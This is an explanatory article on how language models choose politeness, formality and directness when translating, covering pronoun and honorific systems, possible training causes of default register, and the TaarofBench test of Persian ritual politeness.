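# How language models' default politeness, formality and directness show up in translation, and how to measure them

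## What a translation must decide that English leaves open

Translators constantly face problems of pragmatics, the study of how people use and interpret language in particular situations, such as asking a manager for a favour. A phrase that sounds considerate in one language may sound curt or stiff when translated word for word into another. Many people now use large language models to translate. Like a human translator, a model has to choose a level of politeness, formality and directness, often with little guidance from the source text. If it makes the same choices by habit, readers will see the same style in every message, whoever wrote it.

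### One request in four languages

The English request "Could you send me the report by Friday?" can be sent to either a friend or a supervisor. Speakers of French, German, Japanese and Korean would normally word it differently for each.

| | To a friend | To a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| French | Tu pourrais m'envoyer le rapport d'ici vendredi ? | Pourriez-vous m'envoyer le rapport d'ici vendredi ? |
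| German | Könntest du mir bis Freitag den Bericht schicken? | Könnten Sie mir bis Freitag den Bericht schicken? |
| Japanese | 金曜日までに報告書送ってくれる？ (*Kin'yōbi made ni hōkokusho okutte kureru?*) | 金曜日までに報告書を送っていただけないでしょうか。 (*Kin'yōbi made ni hōkokusho o okutte itadakenai deshō ka.*) |
| Korean | 금요일까지 보고서 보내 줄래? (*Geumyoil-kkaji bogoseo bonae jullae?*) | 금요일까지 보고서를 보내 주실 수 있을까요? (*Geumyoil-kkaji bogoseo-reul bonae jusil su isseulkkayo?*) |

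In French and German the difference lies mainly in the pronoun, with the verb changing to match. English had a similar pair until "thou" fell out of ordinary use. *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (1960), by Roger Brown and Albert Gilman, is the best-known account of how people choose between the two forms. It calls the familiar pronoun T and the polite one V, after Latin *tu* and *vos*, and traces the choice to two relations between speaker and listener, power and solidarity. When the choice depends on power, the superior says T and receives V. When it depends on solidarity, both people use the same form, T if they are close and V if they are not.

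The two rules conflict over an elder brother, who is senior but close, and over a waiter, who is subordinate but a stranger. Well into the nineteenth century people followed the power rule, saying V to the brother and T to the waiter. By the 1950s the solidarity rule had largely replaced it. When Brown and Gilman asked foreign students in Boston about six unequal pairs of this kind, only 11 per cent of the French answers, 12 per cent of the German and 27 per cent of the Italian still followed the one-sided pattern. A translator of "you" therefore needs to know how close the two people are and, in some settings, who outranks whom, neither of which the English pronoun shows.

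The Japanese and Korean versions in the table contain no word for "you" and express politeness through the verb. In the Japanese request to a friend, the friend "gives" the favour of sending (*kureru*), whereas in the request to the supervisor, the writer asks whether he or she might humbly receive it (*itadakenai deshō ka*). In the Korean request to the supervisor, *-si-* honours the person who will do the sending, and the ending *-yo* is polite to the person reading. *Politeness Pressure on Grammar* (Rhee, 2019) describes Korean politeness as highly grammaticalized, meaning that the grammar itself marks it.

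Japanese and Korean both have pronouns for "you", but a translator who uses one to keep the English word may get the politeness wrong. According to Helmbrecht's *Datapoint Japanese / Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, Japanese speakers use *anata* to equals and inferiors, and men use *kimi* the same way, so adding *anata* to the supervisor's version would make it less polite. Helmbrecht's Korean entry, *Datapoint Korean / Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, lists *caney*, which a parent-in-law may use to a son-in-law, and *elusin*, a deferential form that people rarely use.

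English is one of many languages whose word for "you" doesn't change with politeness. *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), covers 207 languages, and 136 of them make no such distinction. Another 49 have two levels of politeness and 15 have more than two. Speakers of the remaining 7, including Japanese and Korean, mostly avoid the pronoun out of politeness. The difficulty can arise whenever a text is translated from one of the 136 languages into one of the other 71.

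### Norms, acts and face

A *pragmatic norm* is a community's shared expectation about how to say something to a given person in a given situation. For example, according to *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025), American employees open emails to a supervisor with the supervisor's first name and sign with their own, while Japanese business etiquette calls for the supervisor's family name with a job title and the writer's full name at the end.

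A *speech act* is an action a person performs by saying something, such as requesting, refusing or apologising. The words don't have to name the act. "You've been busy here, haven't you?" can be a request to clean the kitchen if someone says it in a dirty one.

*Face* is the public self-image that people try to protect in conversation. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built the most influential theory of politeness on it. They distinguished positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, from negative face, the wish not to be imposed on. Asking a manager for a deadline extension threatens the manager's negative face, while apologizing threatens the sender's own positive face because it admits a fault. In the theory, the weight of such a threat is W = D + P + R, where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is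 how large an imposition the act counts as in their culture. Speakers take more care to be polite as W grows. An English source text may state none of the three quantities, and R can change when the text is translated for another culture, even if D and P stay the same.

*Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) presented this as a universal model, based on detailed study of Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico), and British and American English. *Understandings of Politeness* (Haugh and Kadar, 2013) says the framework still has an unmatched standing inside and outside pragmatics, although critics, most notably East Asian scholars, have charged it with ethnocentric bias. The model fits one aspect of Japanese awkwardly. Someone who remarks that the soup is hot threatens nobody's face, yet still has to end the sentence in a plain form (*atsui*) or a polite one (*atsui desu*). Much of Japanese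 politeness involves continually acknowledging who is talking to whom, whether or not anyone's face is threatened. A translation test that covers only requests and refusals will therefore miss some of the wrong choices a Japanese reader would notice.

*Register* is the variety of language suited to a situation, from casual chat to official writing. "We regret to inform you" and "Sorry, bad news" can introduce the same refusal. An *honorific* is a grammatical form or suffix that marks respect or social rank, like the Japanese suffixes *-san* and *-sama* after a name. Some honorifics show respect to the listener, others to the person being discussed. To say that a teacher is going somewhere, a Japanese speaker can use *ikimasu*, which is polite to the listener, or *oide ni naru*, which shows respect for the teacher.

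*Directness* is how openly speakers state what they want. Tenzer and colleagues place "I'm asking you to clean the kitchen" near the top of the scale and the remark about being busy near the bottom. *Softening*, which linguists call mitigation, is wording that reduces the force of a request, refusal or criticism. It can be part of the sentence itself ("I was wondering if you could present a week earlier") or a neighboring sentence, such as a reason or an advance apology. Japanese writers often open with an apology such as お手数をおかけいたしますが, roughly "I will be putting you to trouble, but". These categories come from a coding scheme by the linguists Juliane House and Dániel Kádár.

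Directness and softening are separate choices. "I'm sorry to be a nuisance, but I need the report by Friday" is both direct and softened. Honorifics don't determine either one. 送ってください (*okutte kudasai*, "please send it") has a polite ending but is still close to an instruction.

### Wrong form, or wrong reading of the situation

The standard classification of such errors comes from the linguist Jenny Thomas. In 1983, she defined pragmatic failure as "the inability to understand what is meant by what is said" (quoted in Shleykina, 2021) and distinguished two types.

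*Pragmalinguistic failure* is a problem of language in which a speaker intends one force but uses a form that native speakers take to have another. In an example from Tenzer and colleagues, a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m., and doubts it, may reply 可能です, "It is possible". The employee has judged the situation well, and a Japanese colleague would hear the hesitation, but an American who reads the literal English translation is likely to take it for a yes.

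*Sociopragmatic failure* occurs when a speaker knows the linguistic form but misjudges what the social situation calls for. *Sociopragmatic failure revisited*, a study of communication between Brazilians and Americans, discusses an email that includes the question "Will she allow me to take sociolinguistics?" The English is correct, but the recipient found the message impolite because the writer had ignored the difference in power between them and asked too directly.

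Thomas conceded that the line between the two is sometimes fuzzy, and machine translation blurs it further. Suppose a model translates an employee's email to a manager with German *du*. The model may have learned poorly when Germans use *du*, or the input may not have shown that the reader was a manager. The output is the same in both cases, but adding the reader's position to the input can separate them. If the model then switches to *Sie*, it could already produce the right form and lacked the information. If it keeps *du*, more context of that kind will not help.

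### What counts as a default

A model's *default* is what it produces when nothing it receives, including the text to be translated, indicates who is speaking to whom or for what purpose.

A default is not in itself a fault, because a translator into French must choose between *tu* and *vous*, and a human with no information would also have to guess. It becomes a problem when it leans one way and is often wrong for the people who use the system. A default can also vary between runs. A model that writes *vous* in nine runs out of ten and *tu* in the tenth still has a default, but one trial would not reveal it.

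Some descriptions say that language models usually carry English habits of directness and informality into other languages, others that they pull every text toward a neutral style, and others that they favour the formal register of written prose. Each tendency would produce different errors. An overly casual email to a Japanese manager would fit the first description and count against the third, while a stiff, official-sounding note to a friend would do the reverse.

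Real tests seldom isolate a default perfectly. Tenzer and colleagues gave GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that has since been superseded, five English emails from a subordinate to a supervisor and told it only to translate them into Japanese. The model kept the first names and added *-san* or *-sama*. The instruction did not mention rank, but the emails contained clues. One asks for more time on a report "you asked me to put together", from which an attentive human translator might have worked out the relationship. The result therefore reflects both how the model translates without information and how much it uses hints.

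### Three faults in an accurate translation

A translation can keep every fact in the source and still go wrong in at least three ways.

The first is a *wrong form of address*. "Könntest du mir bis Freitag den Bericht schicken?" preserves the request, the report and the deadline, but the informal *du* is unsuitable for most supervisors one addresses as *Sie*. The error can be harder to spot. GPT-4.5 used a first name plus *-san*, which would pass a check that only looked for an honorific, although Japanese business etiquette calls for a family name and a title.

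A translation can have the *wrong degree of directness* even when its form of address is right. *Okutte kudasai* after a correct name and title still tells the supervisor what to do. Conversely, a Japanese writer's hedged objection, translated literally into English, may leave an American reader unaware that anyone objected. People disagree about how far a translator should adapt a blunt source for readers who expect indirectness, but changing the message's apparent force by accident helps neither side. Address and directness seem to need separate checks. In the emails that Tenzer and colleagues studied, GPT-4.5 moved from first names to family names when the prompt described the Japanese supervisor, but the level of directness shifted only slightly and inconsistently.

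The remaining fault is a *flattened tone*, in which differences in tone between source texts shrink or vanish in translation. Suppose a model translates both "I am so, so sorry about this mistake" and "Apologies for the mistake" into French as "Je vous prie de m'excuser pour cette erreur." The pronoun suits a supervisor and the sentence is a proper apology, but the French reader can no longer tell a distressed colleague from one observing a formality. Because each translation might be reasonable on its own, an evaluator has to compare several texts of differing tone with their translations to detect this fault. Fixing one fault can also cause another. For example, an instruction to write formally might correct the pronoun but flatten the apology.

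### Whose norm

Each of these judgements depends on a norm, and norms differ within a country and within a language. In most varieties of Spanish, speakers use *tú* with colleagues and younger people and *usted* with bosses and the elderly. In Argentina and Uruguay, people use *vos* with those closest to them. In parts of Colombia and Costa Rica, people use *usted* even with children and animals, so a message that addresses a friend as *usted* sounds cold in Madrid but may be ordinary there. An evaluator therefore has to know who the readers are before marking *usted* as a wrong translation of "you".

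Workplaces and age groups differ as well. Some German companies have staff address customers as *du* to set a modern tone, while in others employees say *Sie* to their boss for decades. Danes have largely given up the polite pronoun *De*, and the Danish government uses *du* except in health information for elderly readers, where it keeps *De*.

Researchers who describe a national norm usually describe a narrower group. Brown and Gilman's published comparison is based on 50 Frenchmen, 20 Germans and 11 Italians, all male students from professional families in large cities. They excluded the occasional working-class informant because they expected more regional variation in that class, and they also argued that a man's habitual choice of pronoun reveals his class and politics. Tenzer and colleagues likewise test one relationship, a subordinate writing to a supervisor in a multinational technology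 firm. In such work, "the Japanese norm" means what that group expects in that situation. The same honorifics in a note between two old school friends would seem cold or joking.

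## Why language models lean toward the habits of their training text

Developers build a language model in stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a huge collection of text. In *instruction tuning*, developers train it on example instructions with good responses, which often include translations. In *preference training*, they adjust it toward responses that people, or a second model trained on people's choices, rate more highly. A default level of politeness could enter at any of these stages. The best evidence concerns literal phrasing, which experimenters have reduced by changing the training examples. For the other causes, researchers have found a tendency in the training text or inside the network, but they have only inferred that it leads to a wrong *du* or an apology that loses its nuance.

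### Pretraining text is mostly English and mostly written

English made up 93 per cent of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025). For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports 89.70 per cent English, 0.17 per cent German and 0.13 per cent Chinese. The German share still came to 3.4 billion tokens, enough to contain both *du* and *Sie* many times. Both models are old, and developers of newer ones often do not publish the mix of languages.

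Conversation is scarce even within English. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used automatic labels to divide a large English web corpus by register. Wikis and information sites made up about 695 billion tokens, news and blogs 545 billion, discussion forums 314 billion, and interviews and speeches 32 billion. Even interviews differ from everyday exchanges such as a colleague asking for a report.

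Myntti and colleagues trained small models, each on a single register, and found large differences in their scores on knowledge and reasoning tests. They did not measure tone. Scores fell when forum discussions or spoken text replaced some of the instructions, descriptions and opinion pieces in the training data. This suggests that developers who select training text by such scores could make the imbalance worse by leaving out conversation.

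The two imbalances may not push in the same direction. English text contains neither *du* nor *Sie*, so a model has to learn when to use them from German text. If that text is mostly edited prose, the model's German will probably be stiff. Counting forms of address can test this explanation. English habits could make German output more casual only if the model transferred them from one language to the other.

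### How a majority form takes over

Suppose 60 per cent of the German training sentences that fit an open request use *Sie* and 40 per cent use *du*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text well. If it gives *Sie* the probability *q*, its average loss is −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.6. So a well-trained model learns the 60/40 split.

What the model writes also depends on *decoding*, the procedure that chooses words using the model's probabilities. A system that always chooses the most likely form will write *Sie* every time, so a 60/40 split becomes 100/0. A system that samples in proportion to the probabilities will write *Sie* in 60 per cent of runs. Many systems fall between these two. They raise each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a setting called temperature, and rescale the results to sum to one. At *T* = 0.5, probabilities of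 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, or 69 and 31 per cent after rescaling.

The table shows the expected results for 100 messages when 60 readers expect *Sie*, 40 expect *du*, and the source text gives no clue which is which.

| Decoding | *Sie* written | *du* to a reader expecting *Sie* | *Sie* to a reader expecting *du* | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw (*T* = 1) | 60 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
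| *T* = 0.5 | 69 | 18 | 28 | 46 |
| *T* = 0.2 | 88 | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Always the likeliest | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

An engineer who counts only errors would always choose the majority form, because that produces the fewest. But every remaining error then affects readers who expect *du*.

*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) found this effect with gendered pronouns in older, dedicated translation systems. Those systems used beam search, which keeps several candidate translations and returns the most probable one it finds. Beam search overused the pronoun gender that was more common in the training data, which was female for translation into German and male for translation from German and French into English.

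*To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) studied sentence patterns that copy the structure of the source. Beam search favoured these patterns most strongly when they made up about half of the cases in the training data, where a small advantage is enough to decide the outcome. It also favoured many patterns that human translators rarely used, so it was not simply choosing the most common structure.

Chat systems often sample at random, so their output need not reach 100/0. But the model's probabilities can themselves be more lopsided than the training text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on an artificial language with known probabilities. Most of the models gave common options too much weight, although some trained on the smallest samples spread their output too widely. A real model might therefore turn a 60/40 split into something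 like 70/30 before decoding begins.

### The middle layers lean toward English

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer updates this vector in turn. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector *h* by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The *logit lens* applies this last step early, computing softmax(*Wh*) from the vector at a middle layer. The result shows which token would get the highest probability if processing stopped there.

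Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens on Llama 2. In one prompt, the model had to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese. The final layer correctly gave 花, but middle layers gave the English word "flower", which was not in the prompt. In the largest version, neither language stood out in the first 40 of its 80 layers. English then dominated until about layer 70, when Chinese took over.

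Wendler and colleagues thought it more likely that the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no one language but lie closer to English words than to others, because the model saw so much English in training. The nearest label for the concept of a flower, for example, is the English word "flower". They preferred this explanation to the idea that the model translates into English first and then into Chinese, because the middle-layer vectors pointed mostly in directions that have little effect on the choice of the next token, and so held much more than an English word. They thought this lean toward English might bias what a model writes, but left the question to later work.

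Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the method to whole sentences in four newer open models. For each word a model generated, they checked whether its English equivalent had appeared in the earlier layers. In Mandarin, this happened for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2 27B but 41 per cent in Aya 23 35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages. They also tried to push sentences toward a topic by adding a vector for that topic to the model's internal state. Vectors computed from English worked better than those computed from the output language.

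How this bears on politeness is unclear. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in Aya and Llama 3.1, articles and prepositions rarely did. Politeness often depends on small grammatical choices that have no English equivalent, such as the Korean ending *-yo*. Pronouns may be more likely to pass through English, since in one Dutch example the pronoun appeared as "they". If German *du* and *Sie* both pass close to "you", the model must represent the difference elsewhere in the vector. Models evidently can do this, since they write both forms, but Schut and colleagues did not test how reliably.

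The amount of English found in a model's layers also depends on the method used to read them. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, read the same vectors in three ways. The plain logit lens gave English the most weight. A "tuned" lens, which first adjusts each layer's vector to resemble the final one, favoured the languages of the task, and so did a statistical comparison with the vectors typical of each language. English was also less prominent in more multilingual models. These results do not refute the earlier work by Wendler and colleagues, who avoided the tuned lens because training it to predict the final word would hide any intermediate step through English. Bayazit and colleagues accept that nobody has a ground truth for judging the three methods.

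Even if a model leans strongly toward one language internally, this might do little harm. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) found that a model does not always need a consistent internal language to do well, because its last layers adapt to the target language. However, the translation questions had single-word answers, so they tested meaning rather than tone.

*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that tone can carry over between languages. They studied Gemma 2 9B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's vectors into many separate features. In English, Hebrew and Russian, they compared slang and literal uses of the same words, such as "fire", and listed the 100 features that best separated the two in each language. At the deeper of two layers, ten features appeared on all three lists. When they shuffled the labels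 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the highest was 7. Adjusting the shared features changed how formal the output was, even in six languages not used to find them, including Japanese and Thai.

A casual habit learned mainly from English could spread to other languages this way. But 210 features appeared on only one of the three lists, so most of what the model uses to recognise slang is specific to one language. Slang also differs greatly from honorifics, and a feature that several languages share may not have come from English.

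### Training on translations teaches literal phrasing

*Translationese* is wording that carries traces of the source language and so reads unlike text by a native writer. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked three expert translators to mark overly literal passages in the output of several models, and counted a document as affected when they marked more than a fifth of it. When GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, translated from English into Chinese, 43 per cent of its documents were affected. Asking it to polish its own translations lowered the figure to 25 per cent. Specifying the desired style in the original prompt lowered it only to 35 per cent, and slightly worsened the result from German into English.

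So the model could write more naturally than it translated. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was the examples models learn to translate from. They had the experts mark overly literal text in a sample from a widely used training set. In 40.4 per cent of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2 per cent of the German–English ones, the experts marked more than a fifth of the text.

They tested the idea by retraining two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three versions of the same data: the original human translations, new GPT-4 translations, and the originals polished by GPT-4. Among the Llama models, the experts gave the one trained on polished translations an average rank of 1.4 in English–Chinese, where 1 is best, against 2.3 for the originals and 2.2 for the new translations. Both new versions used GPT-4, so its involvement alone cannot explain the gain. This is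 the strongest causal evidence for any of the proposed explanations, but it concerns literalness, not politeness.

A word-for-word translation can change a sentence's tone. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) collects 600 subtitle sentences, including "Why don't you go get some sleep?" GPT-5 translated it nearly word for word as *Varför går du inte och sover lite?* The annotators judged that this turns a caring suggestion into a question about why the person is still up. They recommended *Ska inte du gå och försöka sova lite?*, roughly "Shouldn't you go and try to sleep a little?"

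Kunz and colleagues then measured whether smaller models assign higher probability to a human's version or to the output of an older translation system, chosen because it showed signs of translationese. When the prompt did not mention translation, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B assigned higher probability to the human version in 58 per cent of pairs. When the prompt included an instruction to translate and the English sentence, that share fell to 49 per cent. It fell for all 16 models tested, by 7 to 17 percentage points. The second prompt added the instruction and the English sentence together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The translation prompt is also not the whole cause, because even without it, nine of the models assigned higher probability to the human version in less than half of the pairs.

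Translationese also appears in text that models write directly in another language. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell original European Parliament speeches from human translations, using features such as the frequency of grammatical words. On their larger, less carefully filtered dataset, it labelled as translated 60.2 per cent of the passages that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote directly in German, along with 100 per cent of Gemini's German translations and 99.6 per cent of its Spanish ones. On data restricted to confirmed native speakers, it recognised 76.0 per cent of the German translations and 89.7 per cent of the Spanish ones.

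These traces are statistical, and readers may not notice them. In a small sample of German that Gemini wrote directly, one of the researchers, a native speaker, flagged nothing. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the models may work through English internally, or that their training text may contain many translations, but they say their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The classifier flagged less of the models' writing in Greek and Pashto, for which less translated text is likely to exist. That fits the second explanation, but both languages also have very flexible word order, which may have affected the result.

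### Instruction tuning and ratings may fix one tone

One explanation is that people who compare responses tend to prefer a familiar, careful tone, and that training on their choices makes that tone more common until others nearly disappear. The evidence for this is thin, and most of it comes from English. It concerns variety or general formality, not forms of address.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises research that supports both steps. In one study, annotators preferred familiar text. In another, Liu found that instruction tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers, while a common method of preference training reduced it. After that preference training, the model's answers all meant the same thing for between 40 and 79 per cent of the questions in a truthfulness test. However, a factual question may have only one right answer, and answers with the same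 meaning can still differ in tone.

Developers often train a preference model to stand in for human raters, and that model may be a bigger source of the problem than human taste. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models reward surface features of style that people do not. These features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with human choices.

A cleaner test compares a model before and after tuning. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises one such comparison. Instruction-tuned models used nominalizations ("the completion of the report" for "completing the report") 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did, while Llama base models, which had only been pretrained, came closer to human writing. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) also found narrower grammar and vocabulary in instruction-tuned models, but it compared them with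 base models of an earlier generation, so tuning is not the only difference.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that three models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and made the style more formal when they revised people's essays. Even when asked for minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. The study tested finished models and did not identify which stage of training caused these changes.

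Other results contradict this or are inconclusive. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared four base models with their tuned versions and found no statistically significant rise in stylistic divergence. However, divergence rose in three of the four pairs, in one case from 8 to 105, and four pairs are too few to rule out an effect. Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning to shift the internal vectors toward English but found little change. In the Swedish test without a translation prompt, Gemma 3 12B favoured the human wording slightly more often after tuning (58 per cent, up from 55), while a Swedish version of Llama 3 favoured it less often (53 per cent, down from 57). Tuning probably changes tone, but the size and direction of the change seem to depend on the model and its tuning data.

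### An experiment that would separate the causes

The direct test of whether models pick up their register from training text is to train small models from scratch on text that differs in one respect at a time, and then measure their register. Most of the setup for this already exists. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the English share from 90 to 20 per cent. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages, varying the English share from 0 to 100 per cent. The first paper measured internal representations and the second measured prediction loss and task performance, but neither measured forms of address.

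Changing the share of English in the training text also changes the share of the other languages. In the five-language design, going from 20 to 90 per cent English cuts German from 20 to 2.5 per cent. If the model then used *du* more often, the cause could be the extra English or the reduced German. *Double Trouble* (2026) addressed a similar problem in bilingual training by running one comparison with the amount of English matched and another with the total training matched. It then checked whether the difference exceeded the ordinary variation between repeated runs.

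To test what sets a model's default register, experimenters could train models on the same German text with different amounts of English, then hold the English fixed and vary how much of the German is conversation. They would give each model the same requests, with no clue about the reader, and record the probabilities of *du* and *Sie* directly so that decoding could not exaggerate the difference. If English habits drive the default, *du* should become more likely as English increases. If written German drives it, *Sie* should become more likely as conversation decreases, whatever the amount of English. The experimenters could then put the same models through instruction tuning on literal or polished translations, and through preference training, and repeat the measurement after each stage.

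Small models may not behave like the large ones that people use to translate. Researchers can already test somewhat larger models without training new ones, because the developers of OLMo 2 and Apertus, two open model families, have released copies saved during pretraining as well as instruction-tuned versions. Running the same requests through each copy would show when a preference for one form appears, though not which part of the training text produced it.

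## Testing a model within one language before testing its translations

A translated email can be too blunt because the source was blunt, because the model followed the source too literally, or because the model has not learned what the situation calls for in the target language. To test only for the third cause, a tester can leave out the source text, describe who is writing to whom and why, and ask the model to write the message in the target language. If the model then addresses a supervisor with the informal *du* in a German email, its translations are suspect whatever the source text.

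A good result is less conclusive than a bad one. Li and colleagues found that a model can write more naturally than it translates, so a model that passes still needs a translation test. A model that fails may also do better in translation when the choice is already made in the source text. For example, a model that never declines an offer in its own writing can still translate someone else's refusal.

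### A benchmark of Persian ritual politeness

*Taarof* is a system of ritual politeness in Iran. People make offers they expect others to refuse, decline gifts before accepting them, and play down compliments. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios that test whether models can take part in taarof. Each scenario specifies the setting, the user's and model's roles, the context, what the user says, and the expected response.

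| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | Environment | A taxi in Iran |
| *Rᵤ* | Role of the user | Driver |
| *Rₘ* | Role of the model | Passenger |
| *C* | Context | The ride has just ended |
| *U* | What the user says | "Be my guest this time." |
| *Aₑₓₚ* | Expected response | Insist on paying |

The prompt includes everything except the expected response, and the model has to answer as the passenger. Replying "That's very kind, thank you so much!" would be polite, but it would treat a ritual offer as a literal one.

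Sadr and colleagues identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural references, wrote original scenarios, and had GPT-4 produce two variations of each. Five native speakers reviewed the results. Because many of the benchmark's 450 scenarios are variations of others, it contains far fewer independent tests. Etiquette calls for taarof in 70 per cent of the originals and makes it inappropriate in the rest. In one of these, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting, and the CEO would seem disrespectful if he or she declined it. Without such cases, a model could score well by refusing every offer.

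GPT-4 also graded the responses. It received the scenario, the response and the expected behaviour, and judged whether the two matched. The researchers labelled 50 randomly chosen responses by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 94 per cent of them. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could be roughly 84 to 98 per cent.

The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B tuned on Persian text. Newer models have since replaced all of them. For comparison, three groups of 11 people answered 30 of the scenarios. Heritage speakers learned Persian from their families while growing up outside a Persian-speaking country.

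| | Accuracy where taarof is called for | Accuracy where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |

Native speakers gave the expected response in about 82 per cent of the taarof cases, so that is a more sensible target for a model than 100 per cent.

General politeness predicts these scores poorly. Polite Guard, an open-source classifier from Intel, rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's responses as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent met the Persian expectation. For instance, when a co-worker offered to share lunch, Llama 3 thanked them warmly and accepted at once. Language models that assess politeness can have a similar weakness. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts found a model reliable on "please" and "thank you", but less so on hedges and on politeness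 that depends on culture or context.

### What raised the scores

When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, every model scored higher on those that called for taarof. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, DeepSeek V3 32.0, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. Removing "in Iran" from the English scenarios had less effect. It barely changed the scores of the three larger models, though Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna 4.5.

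The larger models had evidently learned more about taarof than their responses to English prompts showed. But part of the gain could come from the models refusing things more often in Persian regardless of the situation, so the scenarios where taarof is out of place also need checking. The judge, GPT-4, could also have introduced errors. *Not What, But How* (2026) warns that a model judge can mistake text for an insider's voice just because it is not in English. Giving GPT-4 a stated expectation to check against should reduce that risk, but 50 hand-labelled responses are too few to show whether it was equally reliable in both languages.

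Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach taarof to Llama 3 8B. The simplest method was to put 12 worked examples in the prompt. They then used *supervised fine-tuning* on good responses and *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. For fine-tuning, they drew 532 training examples from 345 scenarios and tested on the other 105, keeping all variations of a scenario on the same side of the split. Judging from the percentages, 78 of the test scenarios called for taarof and 27 did not.

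| Llama 3 8B | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 37.2% | 63.0% | 43.8% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% | 63.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

DPO also slightly raised the model's score where taarof was out of place, from 17 to 19 scenarios out of 27, so it did not simply teach the model to refuse everything. Some of the new responses were formulas that did not fit the situation. At a cinema snack counter, the tuned model insisted on paying, saying "You're a guest in our home". The judge passed this response because it insisted on paying.

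Training a model on more Persian text does not replace training it on the norm itself. Dorna, a Persian-trained version of Llama 3, scored 40.7 per cent where taarof was called for, slightly below the original model. In *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026) gave seven open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters pairs of statements about Persian customs, including taarof. In each pair, one person followed the custom and another broke it. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63 per cent of the correct behaviours and rejected 73 per cent of the violations. Dorna2, a later version of Dorna based on Llama 3.1 8B, accepted 91 per cent of the correct behaviours but rejected only 30 per cent of the violations. A test with only correct behaviours would have shown a large improvement, but average accuracy over the two kinds fell from 68 to about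 61 per cent. The models made only yes-or-no judgements, so the results do not show how either would word a message.

### Western directness or an outsider's answer

Sadr and colleagues conclude that the models tend toward "Western-style directness", and others, including the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), have repeated this. But a model that doesn't know the ritual and takes each remark at face value, as a newcomer from almost anywhere might, could get the same scores. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) leans toward this second explanation, suggesting that the models were trained mostly on data from other languages, whose speakers have different expectations about behaviour.

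Some of the errors look like directness. Llama 3 produced a reply telling a friend that her sandwich was too plain, and another asking a stranger outright to fetch a jar of saffron from a high shelf. Others have little to do with directness, since accepting a compliment with thanks is no more direct than playing it down. A general tendency to agree could also explain the accepted offers of lunch and free taxi rides, though not the request for saffron.

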